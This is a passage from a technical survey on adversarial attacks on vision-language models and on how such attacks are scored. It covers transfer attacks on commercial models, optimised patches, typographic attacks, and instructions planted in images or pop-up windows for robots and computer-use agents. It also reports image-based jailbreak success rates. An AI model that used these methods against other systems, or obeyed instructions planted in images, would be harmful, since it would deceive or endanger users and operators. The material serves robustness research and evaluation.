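Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks in their guide to evaluating robustness. An attack's success rate should not fall as the budget ε grows. A white-box attacker should do at least as well as one without access to the model's weights, since they can ignore the weights and run the same attack. With an unlimited budget, an attack should almost always succeed, since the attacker could turn every picture grey or replace it with a picture of the target.

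Hardness inversion occurs when results break this order and the attacker seems to do better at a harder task than at an easier one. It is a sign of a weak attack, because anything that worked under the stricter rules was also allowed under the looser ones. The ballot classifier that seemed more robust at ε = 255/255 than at 64/255 is a clear example.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests two versions of an older attack, AttackVLM, on 100 image pairs. One version only transfers images computed on a public encoder. The other starts from such an image and refines it with about 800 queries to the target model. With the same encoder, the first version succeeded on 4, 1 and 3 images against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the second on 3, 2 and 0. Differences this small may be chance, but the queries evidently didn't help AttackVLM. Queries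 did help the paper's own attack, VISTA, which covers parts of the image one at a time, tracks how a model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that matter. Using the target's descriptions instead of those of a freely available model raised VISTA's success against the three models from 93%, 81% and 64% to 97%, 85% and 70%.

Apparent inversions can also come from comparing different tests. Zhang and colleagues changed 55.4% of the captions written by LLaVA, whose vision encoder is closely related to the one they attacked, and 81.7% of those written by GPT-5.4, whose encoder is secret. But for GPT-5.4, they computed the perturbation on three encoders instead of one and randomly transformed the image during the search. Because the attack on LLaVA was weaker, these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 is less robust.

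An attack can pass these checks and still be weak. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran M-Attack, a method from 2025, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got success rates of 2%, 4% and 9% at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. These rates rise with ε, as they should, but VISTA reached 70% on the same model at 16/255.

### When the output is free text

A targeted attack on an answering model usually involves two unrelated pictures, a source and a target. The attacker alters the source to make the model report the target's content. Yuan and colleagues ask the attacked model to describe the altered source and, separately, the target. GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the score is above 0.5. In GPT-4o's instructions, scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and scores of 0.3 to 0.5 mean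 related but not highly similar.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of attack. Yuan and colleagues scored the same results on 1,000 image pairs at four thresholds, all with ε = 16/255:

| Attacked model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |

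Depending on the column, the attack on GPT-5.4 works three times out of four or less than once in 25.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count an attack as successful if it scores 0.3 or higher. With a threshold of 0.5, VISTA's success rates fall from 97%, 85% and 70% to 69%, 59% and 31%. They support the lower threshold with a human check, in which three annotators read 300 model responses without knowing the judge's decisions. The majority verdict matched the judge's in 93.7% of cases and gave a success rate of 77.7%, against the judge's 79.3%. This is good evidence that people accept most of these responses as matching the target, but it doesn't make the success rates comparable with those of a paper that uses 0.5.

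Results at a low threshold also need a no-attack control. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, four older attacks seemed to work 54% to 68% of the time on the open model Gemma 3 at a threshold of 0.3, but only 9% to 16% of the time at 0.5. The same attacks never exceeded 11% on the other models they were tried on. The high rates on Gemma plausibly arise because its descriptions of unrelated pictures have enough in common for the judge to score them as related. Scoring the descriptions of unaltered source images would show how often they count as successes without any attack, but the main captioning tables of Yuan and colleagues, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, and Nie and colleagues don't include these scores.

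Keyword matching is a stricter alternative. Yuan and colleagues have GPT-4o pick up to three nouns from the target's description and check whether those nouns or their synonyms appear in the description of the altered image. For GPT-5.4, 73% of descriptions contained at least one keyword, 52% contained a majority, and 20% contained all of them.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of attacks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report success rates on GPT-5 of 97% for VISTA and 96% for M-Attack, measured by caption similarity. When a response must match at least two of three keywords to count as a success, the rates are 39% for VISTA and 63% for M-Attack, so M-Attack, the older attack, conveyed more of the target picture.

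Untargeted attacks have no target description to compare the output with. For captions, Zhang and colleagues use a judge model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and they also report the CLIP similarity between the new caption and the original image. On LLaVA, the average similarity fell from 0.3151 to 0.2971, while the judge counted 55.4% of the attacks as successful. The similarity score is useful for ranking attacks, but it doesn't measure how many captions became false.

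Attacks can be scored without a judge when the questions have known answers. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions from VQAv2, first about the original images and then about altered ones. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. This measure resembles robust accuracy for a classifier, with accuracy on the original images as the baseline. However, it does not measure whether the wrong answers described the attacker's target or something else.

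### Transfer to closed models

FRA-Attack, which Yuan and colleagues published in May 2026, never queries the model it is meant to fool. It computes the perturbation on three public CLIP encoders and damps the fine-grained part of the gradient, which Yuan and colleagues think mostly reflects quirks of the individual encoders. The source images come from the NIPS 2017 competition and the target images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For their curve against ε, they used 100 of these pairs and averaged the results over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

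The table compares this curve with two newer ones, from O-Attack, which Nie and colleagues published in September 2026, and VISTA, which followed in October. The VISTA figures are for the version that queries the target.

| Attack and attacked models | Counts as success | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack, mean of three | above 0.5 | 4.0% | 28.3% | – | 60.0% | 80.0% |
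| O-Attack, mean of six | above 0.5 | – | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% | – |
| VISTA, GPT-5 | 0.3 or more | 26% | 82% | – | 97% | – |
| VISTA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.3 or more | 11% | 46% | – | 85% | – |
| VISTA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 or more | 1% | 5% | – | 70% | – |

All the curves are steep between 4/255 and 16/255, the range that most papers use. FRA-Attack's 4.0% is 12 successes in 300 attempts, and its 80.0% requires a budget that Yuan and colleagues place far above what researchers conventionally regard as imperceptible. Testing at only one budget can mislead. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA and two older attacks each succeeded 4% or 5% of the time at 8/255, so an evaluator who tested only that budget would have called the model robust and the attacks equally good.

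Averages also hide large differences between models. FRA-Attack's average success rate of 60.0% at 16/255 combines 43% on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% on Gemini 3 Flash. The number of encoders used to compute the perturbation matters even more. When Yuan and colleagues used one encoder instead of three, success fell to 6%, 23% and 14%, respectively.

FRA-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 44.5% of attempts and O-Attack in 77.2%. These results are reasonably comparable because both attacks were tested with the same threshold, budget and image sources, and use nearly the same encoders. Both teams also ran the older M-Attack and FOA-Attack on GPT-5.4, and Nie and colleagues measured success rates 5.7 and 7.7 points higher than Yuan and colleagues did. This suggests that Nie and colleagues' test was slightly easier, but not by enough to explain the 33-point gap between FRA-Attack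 and O-Attack. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, four still older attacks failed in all 100 attempts each. GPT-5.4 therefore appeared completely robust to those attacks but resisted less than a quarter of O-Attack's attempts, because the attacks had improved.

VISTA is much harder to compare with other attacks. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 64% success without querying the model and 70% with queries. FRA-Attack reached 92.1% on the same model under the same two conditions five months earlier. But M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time in the VISTA paper and 77.0% in the FRA-Attack paper. Chance cannot explain this difference, since the 95% confidence interval around the 9% is 4.8% to 16.2%. The settings of M-Attack may have differed, or the commercial service may have handled the images differently. Neither paper explains the discrepancy,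 which is larger than VISTA's whole advantage over M-Attack on this model.

Zhang and colleagues report 81.7% on GPT-5.4, higher than O-Attack's 77.2%, with a nominal budget of only 8/255. However, their attack is untargeted, so it doesn't have to make the model produce a particular description, and their 8/255 is an average that some pixels may exceed.

Nobody outside the companies can run a white-box attack on these models, so outside researchers have no stronger result to compare the transfer rates with. A low rate may mean that the model is robust or that the public encoders approximate it poorly. Letting the models reason for longer did not protect them much. Enabling reasoning changed FRA-Attack's success rates by less than three percentage points, and O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. Yuan and colleagues suggest that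 the attack corrupts the visual evidence before the reasoning begins.

### Changing what a model sees and telling it what to do

All these transfer attacks change how the model describes an image's contents. Attacks that use the pixels as an instruction, or to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse, have transferred far less well. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested images computed to make a model answer harmful requests across more than 40 open models. The images worked on the models they were computed for, including groups of models attacked together, but had little or no effect on others. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no clear difference. Transfer was partly successful only between nearly identical models, such as successive training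 checkpoints of a single model.

One possible reason is that separately trained encoders have to represent the same subjects, such as dogs and trains, while different language models need not react alike to an unnatural input. The caption results fit this explanation, because success drops quickly as the required detail increases. FRA-Attack got at least one keyword into 73% of GPT-5.4's descriptions but every keyword into only 20%, and a planted instruction would probably have to arrive more or less complete. The evidence is indirect because none of those tests measured whether a model obeyed an instruction.

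An attacker doesn't always need the model to obey. Nie and colleagues altered images from UnsafeBench, a dataset for testing content moderation, and asked models whether each image was unsafe. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. They count every unsafe image that a model passes as a success, so the success rate on GPT-5.5 is 90.9%, although the model passed 23.7% of the images before they were altered. In one case the model described a violent scene as people walking near a wall and judged the image safe, which would have been correct for the scene it described.

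## How patches, written words and overlays mislead a model

An attack within a perturbation budget combines many small changes. An attacker who may make conspicuous changes can mislead a model in three ways. An optimised patch is a computed pattern to which the model responds more strongly than to the real objects in the picture. A written word can influence the model's output more than the object beside it, because models trained on images and captions learn to read. Text can also act as an instruction when a model that controls a robot or a computer follows the words on a sign or in a pop-up window as if its user had typed them.

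These mechanisms are easy to confuse because all of them can take the form of a sticker. In one stop-sign attack, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers that spelled LOVE and HATE. People could read the words, but the stickers worked as a patch. The classifier could identify only 17 kinds of road sign and had no general ability to read, so the words could affect it only as black and white shapes.

### Optimised patches

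A patch attack fills the masked region in the general formula for visible manipulations with a computed pattern $p$:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$$

An attacker who knew which picture the model would receive, and where the patch would appear in it, could compute $p$ with gradient steps like those of PGD. The attacker would only have to clip theValues to valid colours, with no projection back into a budget. But a printed sticker's position, size, angle and lighting vary between photographs, so a pattern that works in one may fail in the next.

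The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Instead of optimising the pattern for one picture, the attacker optimises its average effect over many random variations. Brown and colleagues adapted the idea to patches:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

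The operator $A$ applies a transformation $t$ to the patch, such as rotating or enlarging it, and pastes it onto the image $x$ at location $l$. At each step, the program randomly samples several images, locations and transformations, pastes the transformed patch into each image, and changes the patch's pixels to make the target label more likely on average.

Suppose a fragile patch gives the target label a probability of 99% at one position in ten and 1% at the other nine, while a steady patch gives it 60% everywhere. The average log probability is about −4.1 for the fragile patch and −0.5 for the steady one, so the search selects the steady patch. The search also averages over images, so the finished patch can work in scenes the attacker has never seen. Once one person has computed it, others can download and print it.

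Brown and colleagues varied the image and the patch's position, size and angle, but not the lighting. For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues also simulated lighting changes, camera noise and printer colour errors. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and recognised a turtle twice. A baseball with a pattern meant to produce the label "espresso" worked less often, in 59 of 100 photographs.

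The turtle still looked like a turtle, because the method penalised differences in colour from the original. Attackers can therefore average over transformations under both threat models. However, Athalye and colleagues found that patterns generally need larger perturbations to withstand more variation. A perturbation budget sets only a maximum size, but physical perturbations also have a minimum, because the camera may not register changes as faint as those in digital attacks.

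Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's power to the way image classification works. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item. The patch is more salient to the network than any real object. In a control experiment, pasting in an ordinary picture of a toaster worked much less well than the computed patch, which fits this explanation. Based on this explanation, they expected a system that labels each object separately to report a toaster where the patch is and recognise the rest of the scene as usual.

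An attacker who knows less about the target needs a larger patch. One who has full access to the model, knows the image and will accept any wrong answer needs to change very little. Earlier researchers had fooled a classifier on most of its small test pictures by changing one pixel out of 1,024. A patch that must produce a chosen label on an unfamiliar model, in any scene and at any position, has to cover far more of the image. When Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on another developer's image-recognition app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

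Eykholt and colleagues computed their stop-sign stickers in a similar way, but adapted the method to physical conditions. They photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial variations such as changes in brightness. Their loss penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, they first computed a perturbation over the whole sign, using a norm that favours a few concentrated changes. They then placed the mask over the regions where those changes appeared.

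Stickers in an abstract pattern made one classifier label the sign "speed limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test. The LOVE and HATE stickers did so at 10. In video from a car approaching the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, the abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

The conditions favoured the attack. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifiers themselves, had full access to them, and cropped every picture by hand before classification. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the share that this classifier labelled as the intended speed limit fell to 70%, although it still misclassified 90% in total. An object detector has to find the sign in an uncropped scene, which may partly explain the negative result in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues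 later reported that an improved version of their method fooled the YOLO detector.

Newer patches also target models that write text. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, an openly available captioning model. BLIP's encoder divides each image into squares. The attack finds the squares that receive the most attention across a batch of images, then optimises their pixels until BLIP's caption contains a chosen term. The finished pattern goes into the same squares of every image. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target caption, the same kind of loss that attackers use within a perturbation budget.

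Parekh computed the patterns on 20 photographs and tested them on 50 from a different collection. With harmless target words such as "cake" and "pillow", the attack succeeded 52% of the time on average when it changed three squares, 84% with five, and 94% with seven. With offensive terms, it succeeded 95% to 96% of the time with seven squares. A variant that scattered its changes over the image had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels for comparable results.

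The paper describes the change as 7 of 577 squares, or 1.2% of the image. A 384 × 384 pixel image has only 576 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, so the 577th is probably an extra vector that the encoder adds to represent the whole image. Excluding it still gives 1.2%.

This is a much smaller area than a printed patch needs on an unfamiliar model, but the task was easier. Parekh had BLIP's weights, tested no other model and worked only with digital files, where an attacker can line the pattern up exactly with the encoder's grid. That would be very hard to do with a sticker in front of a camera. Parekh limits the number of squares to keep the change imperceptible, but states no ε for the pixels inside them, and the older attack the method builds on left those pixels unlimited by design, so seven squares of noise can be plainly visible even if they cover little of the image.

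### Written words

A note saying "taxi" can mislead CLIP without any optimisation because CLIP recognises written words. In 2021, Goh and colleagues partly explained this by finding that some individual units in the model, which they called multimodal neurons, responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. One responded to a picture of a spider, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Such a unit's activity alone doesn't distinguish a spider from the word, so the word can count as evidence for the animal.

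Later research traced how written text reaches CLIP's image embedding. CLIP's vision transformers compute the embedding from an extra vector called the class token, which collects information about the whole image through several attention heads in each layer. Each head assigns a weight to every square of the image and adds a weighted mixture of the squares' contents to the class token.

*Dyslexify* reports an experiment on photographs with a wrong label printed on them. At each layer, one linear classifier predicted the object from the class token, and another predicted the printed word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the final layer.

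The rise began only after layers in which a few heads put unusually large weights on the text. To test whether these heads cause the errors, the experiment fixed the share of their attention that went to the class token instead of the image. The larger this share, the less the printed word influenced the model's answer. The selected heads made up at most 10.1% of a model's heads, so the effect depends on a small part of the network.

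An attention head can attend to text without passing on its content. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) raised this objection and examined what individual heads encode in five CLIP models. They broke each head's output down into features and collected the images that activated each one. Some features responded to pictures that looked alike, such as photographs of Siamese cats, while others responded to pictures that shared only similar lettering.

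Many heads contained mostly features of one kind, and Liu and colleagues left the more mixed heads unclassified. When they cut the text heads off from the image, average accuracy on one set of photographs with misleading labels rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, which is strong evidence that much of the attack works through these heads. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, had already weakened the attack by suppressing text-related features, but had not identified the heads responsible. Goh and colleagues had studied a version of CLIP with an older, convolutional encoder, so the neurons they found may not be part of the same mechanism as these heads.

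A printed word can mislead a model that answers questions about images even when the encoder has passed on all the information the model needs. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* compares CLIP with LLaVA, which uses the same kind of encoder, on the same images. LLaVA could to some extent distinguish the picture from the word printed on it, and it answered questions about the word correctly. But when it had to choose between the right answer and the wrong one printed on the image, it often chose the printed one. The error in these cases seems to arise after the model has extracted both pieces of information, when it weighs them against each other.

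The same paper varied the text's height from 3 to 15 pixels, its opacity from 25% to 100%, and its colour and position. Text that was easier to see misled the models more. Attackers who use words therefore have a reason to make the edit conspicuous, which a budget chosen for imperceptibility would not allow.

The choice of word also matters. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) took 100 image questions that LLaVA had answered correctly and put different words in the middle of each picture. For a question about what was on a person's left wrist, "bracelet" suits both the question and the picture, "tattoo" suits only the question, "bench" suits only the picture, and "Jessica" suits neither. Words that suited both misled the model most often, and words that suited neither misled it least often.

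Cao and colleagues also moved a word across two images in steps of 10 pixels and measured how strongly it shifted the model towards the wrong answer. The effect was strongest near the object in question, such as a towel when the model was asked for its colour. Two images are too few to establish a rule, but in their larger tests, words near the relevant object also worked better than words in the centre.

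### Instructions and interface elements

Asking a model what a picture shows helps to distinguish misclassification from following written instructions. A model misled by the word "taxi" will identify the clock as a taxi. If a model follows an instruction on a street sign, it may still describe the street, the sign and its words correctly, but it has treated those words as if they came from its user or developer.

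Answering models are vulnerable to instructions written in an image because the language model receives the image alongside the question and has been trained to follow instructions. Nothing in a photographed sentence reliably shows who wrote it or whether that person is allowed to give the model instructions, so the model has to infer both from context. A better vision encoder would not solve this problem and might let attackers use smaller text.

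In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) studied a slowdown attack on robots that use vision-language models to choose their actions. The attacker places a readable sign in the camera's view, with text that calls for long deliberation. A longer reply takes longer to generate, so a robot in traffic may act too late. The attack succeeds if it causes this delay, whether or not the eventual decision is right.

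Every sign text slowed all three models in tests on 3,000 road images that were not used to prepare the attack. The largest slowdown was by a factor of 6.96, and a printed sign reached 4.74. These are the strongest cases, and a factor only slightly above 1 would be unlikely to endanger anyone.

Readable text can also be optimised. Most of it does not slow a model down, so Han and colleagues chose the wording of their signs with an automated search that recombined parts of sentences and kept those likely to lengthen the reply. The search needed only query access to the model.

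On a computer screen, the instruction can be an interface element. A computer-use agent is a model that receives screenshots and responds with actions such as clicks and keystrokes. An attacker who controls part of a web page, for instance through an advertisement, can draw a window there with a button that seems to belong to the agent's task. An agent that clicks the button may have located it and read its label correctly but been wrong about who put it there. If the attacker has copied a genuine system message exactly, the agent may be unable to tell the difference from the screenshot.

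A misleading word can also be an instruction. In one example from Cao and colleagues, a model has to say what a car should do while people are crossing the road, and the scene contains an added word meaning that the car should drive on. The model answers that the car should drive on instead of slowing down. It may have treated the word as a traffic instruction, or the word may just have made that answer more likely, as "taxi" does for the clock.

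Audible spoken commands are the audio counterpart of visible manipulation. A voice assistant may carry out an order that comes from a loudspeaker or a video's soundtrack rather than from its owner. The assistant recognizes the words correctly, and everyone else in the room can understand them too, which is not the case with a hidden voice command.

### What takes the place of ε

A threat model without a perturbation budget has to limit visible edits in other ways. The most obvious limit is area, usually a share of the image. An area limit also needs a rule about location, because an attacker who can choose the best place can succeed with a smaller edit. Brown and colleagues tested their patch at random positions, while Eykholt and colleagues and Parekh looked for the places where the model was most sensitive. The edit can even be outside the scene, as in *Adversarial camera stickers*, where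 the sticker goes on the camera.

The rules should also specify what must remain uncovered. If a patch hides the clock, no model can recognise it. Cao and colleagues criticise earlier attacks with words because text in the middle of an image often covers the features that the question is about. A large patch at a random position can also cover them.

If the attack is physical, a printer has to be able to produce the edit. Brown and colleagues had not optimised their patch for printing and suggest that this may explain its weaker results on the app. An attacker who draws on a web page has no such problem, but can use only the part of the page that they control. The attacks in this section combine these limits differently:

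| Attack | Where the edit may go | Limits on its content | Tested in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster patch | Anywhere in the image, at various sizes | None, or closeness to a disguise | Yes |
| Stop-sign stickers | On the sign, in selected regions | Printable colours, a shape like graffiti or abstract art | Yes, including from a moving car |
| Caption attack on BLIP | Three, five or seven fixed squares | No stated ε | No |
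| Words blended into a scene | A surface that could plausibly carry writing | One to three simple words that look natural there | Yes, in four scenes |
| Slowdown signs | One region in the camera's view | Text that a person can read | Yes |

Naturalness is the hardest of these limits to define. Cao and colleagues built a system in which GPT-4o plans the attack. GPT-4o chooses a misleading word, then picks a suitable surface, such as a wall or a T-shirt, from a numbered map of the objects in the picture. It has to avoid places where people would not expect writing, such as water or faces. An image generator then paints the word onto the surface.

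They had ChatGPT rate how well the text fitted into the scene on a scale from 0 to 10. The blended text averaged between 4.72 and 6.14, depending on the set of images, compared with 0.77 to 3.28 for words placed in the centre, but it was still far from seamless. Because the ratings came from a model, they don't show whether passers-by would notice anything.

Making the added words look natural can lower an attack's success rate. When LLaVA had to recognise objects, words in the centre misled it 43.8% of the time and blended words 39.4%. Blended words did better in most of the other tests, probably because the system also chose the words and their positions more carefully. Against GPT-4o, blended words succeeded 33.8% of the time on average over six kinds of test, compared with 23.4% for words in the centre. These rates include questions that the model got wrong anyway. The rate without any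 attack was 15.8%, so the blended words added 18 percentage points.

Cao and colleagues placed printed copies of the planned words in four real scenes and photographed the scenes again. The words misled several models, including ChatGPT. This shows that the attack can still work when printed, but four cases are too few to estimate how often it does.

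## How visible manipulations are scored

Visible edits have no perturbation budget ε, so evaluators need another way to rule out trivial attacks, such as hanging a poster of a taxi over a clock. Some publish a fixed set of edited images. Others let the attacker choose the edit, as long as the right answer stays clear to a person.

Testing that condition requires evidence about people. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 images in which sharply outlined text lies on top of different text drawn in soft shading. Human participants read both texts accurately. At 512 × 512 pixels, most of the six recent commercial models tested read the outlined text almost as well as people but almost never read the shaded text in full. At 64 × 64 pixels, neither people nor models could read the outlined text, while the shaded text became easy to extract. The study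 measures reading, not deception, but it suggests that a rule about what people can see should also state the size of the image they see.

Evaluators can also report how large the edits were. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add misleading words to photographs. They then counted the pixels in which at least one colour value had changed by more than 20/255. By this measure, the edits covered an average of 16.3% of the picture, with a median of 11.5%. These figures describe the finished edits and were not used to limit their size.

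### Photographs with and without the word

The edits in SCAM, the collection that contains the clock and the taxi note, are fixed in advance. Nine people took its 1,162 photographs with their own phones, indoors and outdoors. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it. The set covers 660 objects and 206 attack words, some everyday terms and others relevant to driving, such as "no left turn". The largest earlier set of real photographs, RTA-100, had 100 objects and 100 attack words.

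Westerhoff and colleagues made two further versions of every photograph. In one, they painted over the handwriting in the colour of the note. The blank note stays in the picture, so a difference in accuracy between versions with and without the word comes from the word, not the paper. In the other, they put the word back digitally, in a single typeface and in the colour of the original ink.

Both matching and answering models choose between the name of the object and the attack word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

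| Model | Word painted over | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.22 | 33.85 | 26.44 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 | 55.42 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 85.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 90.28 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 94.58 |

Guessing between two options gives 50%. CLIP scored well below that, at 33.85%, so the handwriting steered it toward the attack word, which it chose in about two-thirds of the photographs. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored only slightly above 50% with the word present, but got almost all of the same pictures right without it. The commercial models did much better, but their percentages can hide how much the word increased their errors, which rose from 8 photographs to 103 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 6 to 37 for GPT-4o. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how the commercial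 models of late 2026 would do.

Handwritten notes take a lot of work to collect, so most researchers type words onto existing images instead. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a reliable substitute. This looks about right for answering models. On average, both versions of a photograph led to the same outcome 81% of the time, and the two kinds of writing misled the models at similar rates. But across 99 matching models, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and typed words by 36, so a test with typed words overstates the effect of a handwritten note on them.

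### How the design of a test changes the score

SCAM's question always includes the attack word as one of its two answer options. If the options were "clock" and "table", a note with the word "taxi" would support neither. Without any options, a model could correctly and completely describe the image as a clock next to a note that reads "taxi". SCAM's error rate therefore measures how often a model picks the written word when it is one of the options, and it may be a poor estimate of how often the model would mislabel the object without them.

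Other tests offer longer lists of answers. The question in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) lists the right answer and every misleading label the attack method produced, in random order so that a model's bias toward a certain position does not affect the result. A longer list lowers the score that guessing would earn. It also allows errors that the attacker did not intend, which Liu and colleagues report separately. On RTA-100, one CLIP model chose the object 56.3% of the time, the written word 30.8% of the time, and something else the remaining 12.9%. The attack's success rate is therefore 43.7% if any wrong answer counts, but 30.8% if only the attacker's word counts.

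The meaning of the attack text has a large effect on the score. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) took 600 attacked images with their questions from SCAM and two other collections and altered only the region containing the added text. The two models tested averaged 88.92% accuracy without the attack text and 57.08% with it. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, lowering its contrast or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.64%. Altering or removing its meaning, such as by replacing the word with a vaguer one or with meaningless characters, raised accuracy to 86.57%.

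Much of a benchmark's difficulty depends on which attack words its designers choose. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Read or Ignore?* by choosing attack words at three distances from the object's name in a hierarchy of categories. Qwen3-VL, an open model, answered 76.8% of questions correctly when the word came from a distant category, 74.2% at the middle distance and 66.2% when it came from a closely related category. SCAM's words are unrelated to the objects beside them, so an attacker who chose words carefully would probably fool models more often than SCAM's notes do.

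The size of the writing matters too. In SCAM, average accuracy fell as the notes took up more of the picture. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, a study from the network company Cisco, varied font size more systematically, for a different kind of attack. They drew 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and told each model to follow the instructions in the image. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4o, acting as judge, decided that the model had complied. The table shows success rates in percent for some of their twelve font sizes and for the same requests sent as ordinary text:

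| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| Ordinary text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

At 6 pixels, the smallest text size, the success rate was near zero on GPT-4o and Claude but almost a quarter on Qwen3-VL. The paper's abstract describes success at this size as near zero without mentioning the exception. Above about 10 pixels, larger text made little difference for any model. A low success rate at 6 pixels does not show that a model refused, because it may have been unable to read the request.

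The last row is a control in which the request arrived as ordinary text. GPT-4o and Claude complied far more often with this version, so putting the request in a picture weakened the attack. Readers who saw only the image results could easily conclude that the picture had strengthened it. The three commercial models also ran with their provider's additional safety filters switched off, so the rates do not describe a finished product.

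Balakrishnan and colleagues report the 20-pixel setting a second time, as the baseline for tests with rotated and blurred text. The success rate on Qwen3-VL is 43.4% in this second report and 48.2% in the first, and the rates for the other three models differ by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Gaps of a few points between neighbouring font sizes therefore mean little, but the jump between 6 and 10 pixels is much too large to be explained by this variation. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved success on Mistral, from 74.5% to 37.7%, and on Claude, from 18.0% to 8.3%, but left GPT-4o unchanged. A test that uses only upright text would miss this difference, which matters when an attacker puts up a sign in front of a moving camera.

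Even the wording of the question can change the result, though not predictably. Westerhoff and colleagues added a sentence telling models not to let typographic attacks fool them, but the models remained about as vulnerable as before. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* reports that a similar addition helped LLaVA 1.5. The two tests used different images and questions, and neither is a good basis for a general claim about warnings.

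### Averages and worst cases

A fixed set of images also answers a different question from robust accuracy. Write $x'_i$ for the published edit of image $x_i$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{fixed edits:}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x'_i) = y_i\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst allowed edit:}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{vis}}(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x') = y_i\big]$$

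If the rules allow the published edit, a model's accuracy against an attacker who chooses the edit for each image cannot be higher than its accuracy on a benchmark that uses only the published edit, and it may be far lower. Suppose that each of three words misleads a model on 20% of the images, and that no image is affected by more than one word. A benchmark that uses any one of the words gives an accuracy of 80%. An attacker who can try all three on every image and keep the one that works reduces it to 40%.

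In the Cisco results, GPT-4o complied with at most 7.7% of the requests at any font size, but that average combines several older methods for getting past a model's refusals. At 20 pixels, the 125 requests made with a method called TAP succeeded 38.4% of the time, while the 582 ordinary jailbreak prompts succeeded 2.2% of the time. An attacker would use TAP, but the average is low because most of the requests the researchers tested were ordinary jailbreak prompts.

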